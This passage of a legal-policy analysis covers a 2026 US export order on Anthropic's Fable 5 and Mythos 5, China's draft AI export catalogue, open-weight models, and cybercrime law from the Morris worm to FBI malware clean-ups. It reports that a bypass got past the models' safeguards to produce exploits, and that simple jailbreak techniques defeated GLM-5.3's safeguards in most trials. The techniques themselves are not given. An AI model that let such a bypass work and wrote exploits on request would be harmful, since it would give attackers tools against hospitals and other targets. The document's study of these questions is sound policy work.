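Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau, testified at a House hearing in July that the order had no interagency review. He said it needed none because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony does not settle whether Commerce can treat something as an emerging technology before completing the statutory process.

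The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It would clearly support an order against supplying the Chinese military's intelligence service. But Lutnick's order also applied to Danish hospitals and Canadian students, and he did not name any military-intelligence use. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

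Either provision works only if the export regulations cover the model. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never classed a whole AI model as controlled technology, as opposed to the weights or source code behind it. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The regulations' definition includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to AI models of this kind.

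The order was also disproportionately strict compared with the Bureau's own rules on hacking tools. An American company can sell a French bank a penetration-testing framework without a licence under ACE, but the same bank needed a licence under the June order to ask Fable 5 a question about its own code.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When an engineer at a bank in Toronto sends a faulty program to Fable 5 and receives a corrected version, the model does not leave Anthropic's servers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover the mere use of technology.

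The Bureau previously did not consider such use an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote access to cloud software as outside the regulations if the user receives no technology or source code. These opinions were still on the Bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote, and companies widely rely on them. The opinions match how the Bureau treats penetration tests run from American servers.

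For a foreign national inside the United States, the question is whether Anthropic has "released" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the meaning of "released." In a 2016 rule, the Bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users see its answers but never its weights, architecture or source code.

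Giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic the model's weights and architecture, however, probably is a release, because together they are the whole working model. The order therefore had a reasonable legal basis for employees who work directly with the weights, but a weak one for customers.

#### Distillation and the model's answers

Commerce could defend its reading by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, giving it some of the other model's abilities. Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models this way. If enough answers amount to the technology, selling access to a model starts to look like transferring the technology.

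The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn a model into a controlled release.

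The comparison is persuasive, although a large laboratory may find distillation easier than most people find reverse engineering. But distillation requires many queries, so it would justify limits on heavy automated use more readily than a rule against one engineer's request.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology. This avoids the dispute over release, since a user plainly receives the answer. Lutnick did not rely on this theory and instead imposed the requirement on the two models by name.

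It would also cover little of the hacking that worried the government, because the US list leaves out finished exploits, and many transfers of instructions for building them would need no licence under the 2017 exemption and ACE.

#### Congress, chips and other routes

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress at the end of June, would give the Bureau power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think the Bureau needs new authority to regulate such access. This inference is fair but not conclusive, because members of Congress also propose bills to clarify powers an agency may already have.

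In November the Bureau issued an interim rule on foreign companies that rent American computing power abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may then need a licence too. The Bureau based the rule on the chips, which cross a border, and did not treat each customer's use of a distant computer as an export.

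Commerce could also have put models on the control list. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added an entry for model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in the November regulation. Mayer Brown mentions a holding category, 0Y521, that the Bureau could use to publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, notably for Russia, but it protects "informational materials," and a developer could argue that this protection extends to a model's answers.

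#### The lawsuit

A court might have decided some of this in a case brought by Legion LegalTech, an American company that had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. The company sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and that the models and their answers were informational materials.

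Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, so the judge never ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". The government can still make the same claim in another letter. Under the existing opinions and rules, the government would probably have lost the argument about customers, though judges often defer to the executive on national security.

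### Diversion to foreign intelligence, and the needs of defenders

The government has justified the order mostly in general terms. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the Commerce Department's own view of how dangerous the model's spread would be, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

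The order has a sensible argument behind it. A foreign intelligence service could get exploits from Mythos 5 without having its weights, by opening an account through a front company in a friendly country and asking the model for them. A nationality rule limited to China and Russia would not stop this. The model's safeguards would then be the main obstacle, and a method that defeats them works for every user who learns it. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the order's legal basis, accepts that the models' reported abilities give the finding on military intelligence some factual support.

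The weak point in Commerce's action is its choice of Anthropic as the target. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities in its safeguards were minor and common to other models, and the House members asked Commerce whether it had held all models to the same standard. The Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling the company out. Commerce could have addressed these concerns by publishing its evaluation and the standard it applied.

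Katie Moussouris disputes that there was anything to control. She founded the security company Luta Security and sat on the US expert group that helped win the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions. Anthropic showed her the research paper on the bypass. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the paper showed a model doing ordinary defensive work by fixing flawed code and helping to test the fix. She argues that a developer cannot remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She adds that attackers could use other capable models, including foreign ones that US export controls don't cover.

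Moussouris's account conflicts with the press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, which say the bypass made it possible to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. The two accounts may differ partly in their labels, because a test that proves a patch works often has to trigger the flaw, as an exploit does. Moussouris argues convincingly that defenders need this ability, but that does not mean every customer should have it without checks. Anthropic itself had tried to keep Fable 5 from cybersecurity tasks. The 26 June list of approved organisations was closer to a workable answer than the worldwide order, although it left out many legitimate defenders in allied countries.

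Kessler also presented the letter as leverage. An executive order of 2 June had required agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. He testified that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay out of the scheme. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners. A company can decline to join the scheme, but after June it has to consider that a licence requirement may follow.

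### China's draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Exporters may not send a prohibited technology abroad under any circumstances, according to the introduction to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They can export a restricted one with a licence.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. They would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26. The official notice, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists the AI areas as large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing.

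Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) describes a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Two of the draft's AI entries concern hacking. China would prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would restrict the export of technology for discovering vulnerabilities with AI's help. A Ministry of Commerce spokesman said the first could help someone attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and warned of the danger if non-state groups obtained it.

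The catalogue would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to release AI technology as open source for the first time would get an automatic licence, which the spokesman said would allow export almost as soon as the company reports it.

He also addressed the question that Lutnick's order had raised, saying that the core test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad is therefore an export. Letting foreigners use it through an API, app or web page is not an export of the model's technology, and neither is putting a slimmed-down version on a user's device. A Chinese company that runs the model in its own cloud abroad would need a licence but could get it automatically.

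The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters have to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreign party or license it for use abroad. The duty also applies when a foreign party gains ownership or control of the company that holds the technology. The exact technical scope of each entry depends on an annex to the notice, and the spokesman said most entries have specific technical thresholds.

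He also said that the controls would not cover products made with the listed technologies. If that applies to the AI entries, the catalogue would cover an AI system for writing malware but not the malware it wrote. Wassenaar's drafters made the same choice in 2013.

### Can one model contain two technologies?

The Chinese draft puts finding flaws and writing malicious code in different legal classes. This is workable for specialised products. An official could use the manuals to distinguish a program that reads source code and reports mistakes from one that keeps rewriting a piece of malware so that antivirus products no longer recognise it.

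A general model is much harder to classify. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, built *GLM-5.3* on the same base model as its predecessor and attributed every improvement to post-training, the later stage of training on particular kinds of task. The company says the main gains were in coding and longer tasks, and that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. The model set a record on a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities and more than doubled its predecessor's results on benchmarks for exploiting them. Z.ai has no separate malware component to leave out of an export version.

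Defensive and offensive tasks overlap, since a researcher often has to write an exploit to show that a flaw is real. Mutation, which disguises malware, is easier to single out because defenders rarely need it, although antivirus companies may use it to test their own products.

A developer can train a hosted model to refuse to write ransomware but still explain a flaw, and can watch for misuse and close accounts. These safeguards work unevenly. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, and its own safeguards had proved imperfect in the June episode. The recipient of an exported copy of the weights can also train the refusals away, so an official who licenses the export has little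 reason to count on them.

The spokesman discussed licences and API access only for restricted models, which suggests that the ministry expects to treat general models as restricted. He did not explain what happens if a restricted model can also generate malicious code, as any strong coding model can to some degree. If the prohibition applied to every such model, it would block the exports for which the ministry promises automatic licences. A sensible final text would limit the ban to systems designed to generate malicious code, much as Wassenaar uses "specially designed".

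The prohibition may also depend on autonomy. The spokesman described the prohibited technology once as AI-driven and once as autonomously driven by AI. If the second wording is the legal test, China would be using a program's autonomy to decide whether hacking technology can be exported. The Wassenaar entries on intrusion software do not use that criterion.

### What each country counts as an export

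| | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Two named models from one company | 23 AI technologies, whoever owns them |
| A customer abroad uses a hosted model | Export; licence required | Not an export, for a restricted model |
| A foreign national uses it inside the country | Deemed export; licence required | No transfer abroad, so apparently not covered |
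| A customer abroad installs the model | Export; licence required | Export; licence required for restricted technology |
| Weights already public | Outside the export regulations | Outside the catalogue |
| Status | Lifted on 30 June | Draft, with registration in the meantime |

The two governments disagree most about hosted access. China's draft would control transfers that leave a developer unable to filter requests or cut off a user. The US order in June also covered access that Anthropic could still supervise. The Chinese test is better suited to keeping the technology itself at home. But it does little about a foreign user who only wants an exploit, since asking a Chinese model for one through its API would not count as an export. The US order addressed that danger, but it used a legal concept that fits transfers of technology rather than the sale of answers.

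China also published its draft for comment, so companies could see the rule before it bound them, but the registration duty took effect the same day. Foreign observers have watched for signs of wider restrictions on open models. In August, Webster wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. After the draft came out, a Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that the government was not shutting off the supply of open models but was making clear that it could.

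### Open weights

On 16 June, while Anthropic's models were switched off for everyone, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Foreign users who could not reach Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 and run it without anyone's permission. Cody argues that the US order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. These findings suggest that GLM-5.2 could not substitute for Mythos 5 in June, but that a successor would probably come close before long.

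Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only to selected partners on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. Baptista and Chen quote a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It ranked GLM-5.3 first for hacking among the open-weight models it had evaluated and put it about four months behind the US frontier, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

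Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted in April. On the ExploitBench benchmark, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In another test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had nearly caught up with a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release less than five months earlier. Mythos 5 is a later model, so these results do not show that GLM-5.3 had matched the models in Lutnick's order.

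The gap may be wider on long attacks than on single exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

The open-weight objection is therefore strong against any plan to keep such abilities from foreign governments permanently, but weaker against a plan to delay their access. Four months of restricted access lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool, and Anthropic's partners used their head start this way. The June order undermined this purpose by also taking Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks. Open weights also help defenders, since a hospital that cannot get onto an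 approved list can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own software. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can benefit defenders, though they judge its safeguards lax.

Neither American export law nor China's draft rules would recover a model that is already public. American law does not cover published software, and the Chinese draft excludes published technology and provides for quick approval of new open-source releases. The draft would probably have allowed the release of GLM-5.3, unless the ban on malicious-code technology applies to general models.

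*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate, because a developer needs large numbers of them to train the next model. The Bureau's November rule tries to stop Chinese companies from renting those chips abroad. It could slow a successor to GLM-5.3, but people who have already downloaded GLM-5.3's weights can keep using them on their own computers.

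## Criminal law on making, holding and releasing malware

Criminal law applies even to malware that never crosses a border. Some offences cover entering or damaging a system without authorisation. Others cover making, supplying or holding a tool for that purpose, even if nobody has used it.

### Entering and damaging systems

Article 2 of the Budapest Convention covers access to a system, Article 4 covers damage to data, and Article 5 covers serious hindering of a system. Each applies only to someone who acts intentionally and "without right".

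According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty, intrusion should in principle be illegal even if it does no damage, because it can expose confidential data and encourage intruders to commit worse crimes. Some countries disagreed because some intrusions create no danger and hackers have sometimes exposed weaknesses that needed fixing. The treaty therefore lets a country narrow the access offence, for example to intruders who defeat a security measure or have a dishonest intent.

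A person whose worm has no payload commits the access offence when a copy enters a stranger's machine. That person probably also alters data, because the worm writes itself onto the machine, and the explanatory report places the introduction of viruses under Article 4. Some countries require serious harm before they punish altering data. Article 5 is harder to apply because it requires intent to seriously hinder the system, so it may not cover someone whose worm slows a network by mistake.

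The drafters also excluded conduct under lawful government authority, such as action to protect national security or investigate crimes. This exclusion protects officials from their own country's law but not necessarily from another's. In 2020, for instance, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya.

### Tools designed "primarily" for crime

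Article 6 of the Budapest Convention covers making, selling, distributing or possessing tools for committing hacking offences. The drafters feared a black market in such tools and wanted the law to apply before an attack took place. They cited the 1929 treaty on counterfeiting currency as a precedent.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of the offences in Articles 2 to 5. This wording was a compromise reached after long debate. If the offence covered only programs designed exclusively for crime, prosecutors would rarely be able to prove it. If it covered every program, guilt would depend entirely on the defendant's intent. According to the explanatory report, the compromise should exclude most dual-use tools.

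The defendant must also have a direct intent that someone use the program to commit an offence. A separate paragraph excludes tools for the authorised testing or protection of a system.

The "primarily" test is easy to apply to a wiper that disguises itself as an invoice. It is less helpful for an exploit, which gets past a protection in the same way whether a tester or a thief uses it. The code alone may not show which of them the author had in mind, so a court has to rely mainly on evidence of intent.

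#### The British and German versions

Section 3A of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which Parliament added in 2006, applies to any "article", including a program or data, even if it was not designed primarily for crime. A person commits an offence by making, adapting, supplying or obtaining an article with the intention that someone use it for computer crime. A supplier without that intention can still be guilty if they believe that someone is likely to use the article for such a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

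Researchers who publish tools worry about this last rule because they know that some people who download them will be criminals. Publication takes a program out of export control, but it can count as supply under section 3A. The Crown Prosecution Service reduces the risk by telling prosecutors in its guidance to consider whether a tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through legitimate channels, but the guidance does not change the offence.

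Germany's parliament added section 202c to the Criminal Code in 2007. The section applies to anyone who prepares a computer offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. It does not list mere possession. Other sections extend it to preparations for altering data and for computer sabotage.

German security specialists feared that the word "purpose" in section 202c would cover any program suitable for hacking. A security company's manager and a university computing teacher were among those who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because it saw no real risk that they could be convicted, but its reasons narrowed the offence. A program falls under section 202c only if its author developed or modified it intending to commit such crimes, and if that intention is objectively apparent. It is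 not enough that the program is suitable for crime.

The court also considered testers who obtain real malware for their work. The malware may meet the definition, but a tester who has the client's consent is not preparing a crime and so lacks the necessary intent.

#### One testing framework under four laws

Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime largely follows Article 6 of the Budapest Convention. The table compares the two treaties with British and German law, using the example of a company that sells a penetration-testing framework. It shows whether each party involved commits a tool offence. The results for the treaties are those under a national law that copies their wording.

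| What happens | Budapest, Article 6 | UN, Article 11 | UK, section 3A | Germany, section 202c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester holds the framework for work that clients have approved | No | No | No | No |
| The company sells it to a buyer who, it believes, will probably misuse it | No | No | Yes | No |
| A criminal buys an ordinary copy for a planned break-in | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
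| The criminal adapts the copy to scramble a hospital's files for ransom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under all of these laws, the tester commits no offence and the criminal who builds a ransomware version does. The laws differ over an ordinary copy of the framework. The treaties and the German court's reading exclude it, even when the person holding it has bad intentions, because its main purpose is authorised testing. British law has no such exclusion, so police in London could arrest the buyer for obtaining the framework, while police in Berlin might have to wait until he adapted it or tried to break into a system. If he did break in, a German prosecutor might also be able to charge the company with assisting him.

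The British rule is better at stopping a seller who knows that a customer is likely to misuse a tool. But it also makes a legitimate company's liability depend on what it believed about a customer it may know little about. The treaties permit this difference because they set only minimum standards.

The United States has no general offence of making a hacking tool. When it joined the Budapest Convention, it reserved the right not to apply Article 6 to tools designed primarily to damage data or hinder systems. Prosecutors can use other laws instead. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher known for stopping the WannaCry worm, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiracy and to helping advertise a device for intercepting communications. Both charges concerned banking malware he had written years earlier.

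#### The UN convention's slow start

Article 11 of the UN Cybercrime Convention does not yet bind anyone, because the convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) counted 96 signatories on 4 December 2026 but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and, most recently, Viet Nam. The United States had not signed, and UNODC gives 31 December 2026 as the last day for signatures.

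Germany signed the treaty in June 2026, Canada in July, and the Netherlands and India in September, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. India's signature matters because India is not a party to the Budapest Convention. But signing does not oblige a country to create the offences, and Propp notes that national ratification is slow.

Countries can also weaken the tool offence when they join the treaty. Azerbaijan declared that it would treat most acts under Article 11 as crimes only if they cause serious harm, according to the Dutch database. This defeats much of the purpose of a tool offence, which is to let the police act before the tool does any damage.

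### The Morris worm

The leading American case on releasing a worm is *United States v. Morris*, decided in 1991 by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to demonstrate how poor security was on computer networks. It could enter a machine through flaws in two common programs, by guessing passwords, or through a feature that let users of one computer access another without a password.

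Morris did not want the worm to interfere with normal work, so he designed it to use little computing time and to skip machines that already had a copy. But an administrator could stop the worm by programming a machine to report a copy it didn't have, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He expected routine shutdowns to clear out the extra copies.

Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. He had badly underestimated how often copies would contact the same machine. The copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200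 to more than $53,000.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law on computer crime. At the time, the provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or prevents its authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

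#### Intent to enter, without intent to damage

On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole provision, so the government had to prove that he meant to stop people using their computers. The government replied that "intentionally" applied only to access. It said the comma after "authorization" settled the question, but the judges were not willing to decide the case on punctuation.

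In Morris's case, the court looked at how Congress had changed the law. The 1984 version required a person to "knowingly" access a computer and then "knowingly" use, alter or destroy information. In 1986 Congress replaced the first "knowingly" with "intentionally" and dropped the second. Congress explained that it wanted a stricter mental test because it was worried about people who stumbled into someone else's files by accident, which is a concern about access rather than damage. The court concluded that the government had to prove only that Morris intended the access.

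Morris had some good evidence for his reading. A Senate report described the provision as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and a House report called it a "malicious damage" felony. A later Department of Justice manual uses almost the same words as the Senate report and adds that the provision was meant to cover the distribution of malicious code. The court acknowledged such passages but gave more weight to the law's wording and structure. Its reading has the practical advantage of placing the risk of a miscalculation on a person who deliberately breaks into thousands of machines. But it can also make the gravity of the crime depend on luck, since the same intrusion might cost one victim nothing and another thousands of dollars.

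Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authority, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could lawfully exchange messages with other machines on the network. The court rejected this because he had not used the mail program to send mail, and he had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account. He deliberately released a program that would find those computers without his selecting each one.

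#### The law since Morris

Congress has since divided the offence according to what the defendant intended. A person commits the most serious version by knowingly transmitting a program and intentionally causing damage. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois quote the two lesser versions, both of which require intentional access without authorisation. One applies if the person then recklessly causes damage, and the other if the person causes damage and loss, whatever their state of mind about the harm. "Damage" includes any impairment to the availability of a system, so the slowdown of 1988 would qualify.

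The rule in *Morris* therefore still applies, but mainly to the least serious version of the crime, which carries up to a year in prison for a first offence. A prosecutor today might try to prove that Morris was reckless, because he knew extra copies could crash a machine and still programmed the worm to make some.

### Protection for good-faith research

Most countries protect a security researcher who has the owner's permission, but people find many flaws by examining systems without asking. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy covers researchers who access a system solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

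Morris would probably have failed this test, even though he wanted to expose weaknesses. He tried to limit the load on each machine, but he also made the worm hard to find and remove.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, welcomed the policy but said it did not go far enough. The policy instructs prosecutors but gives defendants no rights in court, and a later administration can withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws, or stop a company from suing a researcher under the CFAA's civil provisions. The word "solely" could also cause trouble for people with mixed motives, such as a researcher who hopes to earn a reward.

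#### Reform in Britain

British researchers have even less protection, because unauthorised access is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act regardless of motive. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). The government's legislative plans, set out in the King's Speech of May 2026, included changes to the Act.

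The details disappointed many who had asked for reform. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing sources briefed on the proposals, reports that the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. A researcher who found a vulnerability would have to stop without checking that it was real, though system owners routinely demand such proof before they act on a report.

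The defence would also be open only to British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people, or 0.4 percent of the profession, hold this accreditation. They would have to carry out the tests in person and could not direct junior staff to do them. The proposals did not address whether a test by an AI agent would count.

The government is reportedly concerned that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. This worry is reasonable, since an intruder who is caught can claim to have been doing research. But industry groups told The Record that countries with more permissive rules, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, had not reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. Jen Ellis, an adviser to the British government, objected that a defence tied to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The American policy avoids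 this problem because it depends on the researcher's purpose and care rather than qualifications.

The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. In July 2026 reform campaigners were waiting for the government to introduce it in a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. For now, a researcher who scans a stranger's system has to rely on prosecutors deciding that a case would not be in the public interest, and a company would struggle to buy insurance on that basis. One researcher who had entered a criminal's network told The Record that a senior police officer had reassured them that prosecutors would not consider a case to be in the public interest.

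### Whether spreading is a separate crime

Neither cybercrime treaty has a separate offence of releasing a self-propagating program, and the CFAA, the British Act and the German code do not single out worms either. The Budapest Convention uses technology-neutral language so that its offences can also apply to future technologies.

Some laws impose heavier penalties for attacks on many machines, which a worm can easily reach. Under the CFAA, damage to ten or more protected computers within a year is one of several harms that can raise the maximum sentence for intentional or reckless damage. A 2013 EU directive requires a maximum sentence of at least three years, instead of two, when someone interferes with a significant number of systems using a tool designed primarily for that purpose. EU legislators had in mind botnets, networks of infected computers under one person's control. Both rules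 apply equally to an attacker who breaks into each machine by hand.

California comes closer to a worm offence. Its penal code makes it a crime to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into a system. The definition lists viruses and worms that are "self-replicating or self-propagating" only as examples, so a program that does not copy itself can also be a contaminant, and copying does not increase the sentence.

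China goes further and can make a case easier to prosecute if the malware copies itself. Article 286 of its Criminal Law punishes people who make or spread destructive programs such as viruses, if the consequences are serious. A 2011 interpretation by the country's highest court and its chief prosecution body defines "serious". If a destructive program can copy itself, it is enough that the program has spread and affected the normal operation of computers. For other destructive programs, one way to meet the threshold is to infect at least 20 computers. The interpretation has no similar rule for programs that choose their own targets.

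## Worms and remote clean-ups meant to protect

Mender, the hypothetical program that repairs strangers' routers without permission, has real predecessors. Private individuals have released worms to fight other worms, and police forces have deleted malware from thousands of computers whose owners did not know it was there.

### Welchia and Hajime

In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. About a week later someone released a second worm, Welchia, which used the same flaw. Welchia removed any copy of Blaster it found and tried to install Microsoft's patch, as Bekker reported in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003). Its author had programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004. The security company Symantec still rated it 4 out of 5 for severity and warned that it made computers unstable.

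Most of the harm came from network traffic. Welchia searched for more computers to repair by sending huge numbers of pings, short messages that check whether a machine is there. On large company networks, many PCs then downloaded the patch at the same time, and Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reported that this could bring the whole network down. Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand, and the State Department's visa processing was also affected, according to SmarterMSP, a trade blog.

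The US Navy and Marine Corps network had escaped Blaster. Its managers were still testing Microsoft's patch, because faulty patches had caused trouble before, and planned to install it that week. Welchia arrived first and slowed web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, called the Navy's experience the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms.

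Unlike Welchia's author, the managers knew what their network did and what a bad patch might break. They may still have been wrong to wait a month, since a malicious worm could have used the same flaw.

Investigators never publicly identified its author, so no court ruled on the worm. Good intentions would probably not have been a defence in the United States. Under *Morris*, prosecutors would have had to prove only that the author meant to enter the machines, and anyone who writes a worm to break in and install patches plainly means to do that.

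The motives are less clear for Hajime, a worm that began infecting routers, cameras and similar devices in 2016. It competed for these devices with Mirai, malware that criminals used to flood websites with traffic. Hajime blocked four of the network ports that Mirai and other malware used to get in, and displayed a message from its author that read "Just a white hat, securing some systems." SC Media's *Monster rivalry forming between IoT botnets Mirai and Hajime* gave an estimate of 130,000 to 185,000 infected devices.

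Symantec accepted that Hajime made a device more secure. But its author also kept a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in, and could have turned the devices into a huge botnet at any time. SecurityWeek noted that Hajime made its changes only in working memory, so the protection lasted only until the device restarted. Owners could not know whether the author meant to protect their devices or was waiting to use them for crime. The author's motive hardly matters for the basic access offence, since the author had no permission in either case.

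### How the FBI gets permission

American police can get a court to grant them the authority that Welchia's author lacked. They do so under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants and once limited most of them to property in the judge's own district. In 2013, according to Lerner (2016), a magistrate judge refused the FBI a warrant to hack a computer whose location was unknown, partly because of this limit. The Justice Department soon proposed changing the rule.

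The department also had botnets in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that a large investigation might need action in all 94 federal districts, and prosecutors could not realistically coordinate 94 warrants. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, urged the rules committee to leave the question to Congress, but the committee went ahead and the new rule took effect in 2016.

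A single judge can now authorise remote searches of computers across the country under these conditions:

- the investigation concerns damage to computers under the CFAA;
- someone has already damaged the computers without authorisation;
- the computers are in at least five districts.

Agents normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. They must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but a court can let them delay this, usually for up to 30 days.

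The rule allows agents to "seize or copy" information and does not mention deleting it. Prosecutors argue that agents may seize malware because it is evidence of a crime and a tool for committing it, and that they can seize it by removing it.

### Three clean-ups

**Exchange servers.** In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state broke into email servers running Microsoft Exchange. They left web shells, small scripts that let them return and control the server remotely. Many owners removed the scripts after Microsoft published a warning, but hundreds remained at the end of March. In an affidavit released with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent predicted that most of the remaining victims would not remove the scripts, because the files had unusual names and locations and some victims lacked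 the skill to remove them.

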